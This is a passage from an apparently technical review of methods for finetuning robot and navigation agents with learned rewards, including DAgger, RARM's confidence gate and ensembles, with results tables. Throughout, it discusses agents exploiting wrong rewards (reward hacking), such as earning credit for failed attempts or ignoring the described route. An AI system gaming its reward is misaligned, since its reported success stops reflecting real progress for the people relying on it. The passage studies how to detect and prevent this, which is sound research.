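| Training after imitation | Success | SPL | GPU hours |
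|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 50.5% | – |
| DAgger | 57.1% | 50.7% | 114 |
| Corrections from the last good point | 57.2% | 50.1% | not reported |
| The same, plus reward training | 57.6% | 51.1% | 27 |

The saving in computing time is much clearer than the gain in success rate. With 2,000 independent episodes, each success rate would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the four true rates could be equal. The gain on RxR-CE was more convincing, with success rising from 52.9% to 56.1%.

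Similarity to the described route also rose on RxR-CE, from 61.9% to 63.2%. The reward doesn't include this measure, so the rise is modest independent evidence that the robot wasn't reaching more goals by ignoring the route. But the corrective demonstrations follow the route, so they could have hidden a harmful effect of the reward. Unlike DAgger, the method never shows the robot how to get out of the side room. A test with forced mistakes, like the one by Li and colleagues, would show whether this matters.

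None of these data remedies corrects a wrong reward, and practice in more houses may only make a robot better at exploiting it.

### More cautious rewards

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model for robot arms that gives no credit when its estimate is uncertain. The model compares the robot's last five camera frames with short clips from one successful demonstration. Its comparison network learned from ordinary videos to match clips from the same part of a video and reject reversed clips and clips from elsewhere, so it needs no examples of robot failures.

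Let $q_j$ be how far through the demonstration clip $j$ comes, from 0 to 1, and let $j$ be the clip that best matches the robot's current frames, with similarity $g_j$. The progress estimate $P_t$ and reward $r_t$ are then

$$P_t=\begin{cases}q_j & \text{if } g_j\ge\delta_j \text{ and } q_j>P_{t-1},\\ P_{t-1} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad r_t=\mathbf 1[P_t>P_{t-1}].$$

The confidence threshold $\delta_j$ comes from comparing the demonstration with itself. A robot can't collect reward by repeating a movement, because each level of progress is rewarded only once. It also loses no reward if it undoes its work, because the progress estimate never falls.

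The RARM paper compares the rewards that several models gave to a failed and a successful attempt at folding cloth. Each model gave one unit of reward whenever its progress estimate reached a new high. RARM gave the failure 0.50 times as much reward as the success. The ratio was 0.88 for Robometer, the reward model from the drawer experiments, and between 0.82 and 0.97 for three others. Without its confidence gate, RARM's ratio rose to about 1.89. The gate was evidently essential in this example, but one pair of attempts is too few to tell how often it works.

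Across nine simulated tasks, RARM had the highest overall success. Removing the gate worsened results on both tasks where the team tried it, and making the gate too strict also hurt results because it withheld credit for real progress. The agents learned from scratch and also received the true success signal, which reduces the incentive to fake progress, so the comparison is a mild test of exploitation.

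The tests on real robots started from an imitation policy, the general-purpose model $\pi_0$, and trained only its choice of starting noise. After 30 practice attempts, the RARM-trained robot opened a drawer in 19 of 30 tests, compared with 16 for a robot trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The scores were 17 and 9 for picking up an eraser, and 14 and 5 for passing an object between the robot's arms. Yang and colleagues measured success but did not count wrong-object failures. A wrong drawer that looks like the right one could still produce a confident match, and a good solution that looks unlike the demonstration might earn no reward.

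#### Ensembles

An ensemble measures uncertainty by disagreement. A team trains several reward models and subtracts a penalty from their average score:

$$r_{\text{cautious}}=\bar r-k\,\sigma_r,$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of their scores and $k$ sets the caution. Suppose five models score a stop at a sofa at 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and a stop at the bed at between 0.75 and 0.85. With $k=1$, the sofa's score drops from 0.54 to 0.24, while the bed's stays close to 0.8.

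Most of the research concerns language models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews this research and finds that ensembles make rewards more robust but often need more compute to train or run. The clearest evidence from embodied agents comes from Bakshi and Bose, whose planner achieved a higher true return with a disagreement penalty. They measured this return separately from the learned scores, so it is direct evidence that the planner was not merely exploiting those scores. However, the planner did not finetune a policy.

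An ensemble of reward models helps only if the models make different errors. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, Robometer and RoboReward-8B both gave the wrong drawer a high score, so an ensemble of the two would have shown little disagreement. Re-rendering the images removed that error because it changed the reward model's input. Softer selection among candidate actions limits the damage from an error without correcting it.

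The last column of this table gives any measurement that could have revealed reward exploitation separately from the training score.

| Method | Cause addressed | Best evidence | Known failure | Check for exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying KL penalty | Forgetting; damage from a poor critic | Minecraft agent stalled without it and made diamond pickaxes with it (Baker and colleagues) | Weakest late in training; unrelated skills still disappeared | None |
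| Cloning term (DAPG) | Forgetting | Less practice needed for a robot hand | No guidance outside demonstrated states; memory cost | None in the evidence cited here |
| Frozen layers | Forgetting; unstable training | 58.7%, compared with 52.0% when training the whole model (Sheng and colleagues) | Doesn't stop the remaining parts from exploiting a reward | 20 robot trials per policy, with any collision a failure |
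| Residual attention | Forgetting; damage to image features | 57%, compared with 39% for decoder training (He and colleagues) | Many collisions with pedestrians present | Collisions, which the reward also penalises |
| Reweighted updates (X-NavDP) | Unstable training; missing recovery skills | 61.2% to 84.3% in unseen scenes | No anchor; may magnify critic errors | None: success and SPL only |
| More varied scenes | Overfitting | 70.1% with three collections, at most 68.5% with one (Hong and colleagues) | Doesn't correct a wrong reward | None: success and SPL only |
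| Demonstrations of search | Overfitting; poor coverage | 66.1%, compared with 43.6% for shortest paths (Ramrakhya and colleagues) | Thousands of hours of human work | None: success only |
| Corrections on the robot's own runs (BudVLN) | Poor coverage | 52.9% to 56.1% on RxR-CE, with reward training | Negligible gain on R2R-CE; no practice in recovery | Similarity to the described route |
| Confidence gate (RARM) | Wrong reward | Failed attempt earned 0.50 times the successful one's reward, 1.89 without the gate | Confident mistakes pass | One pair of attempts |
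| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | Wrong reward | True return rose from 834 to 975 (Bakshi and Bose) | Shared mistakes pass | True return, for a planner only |
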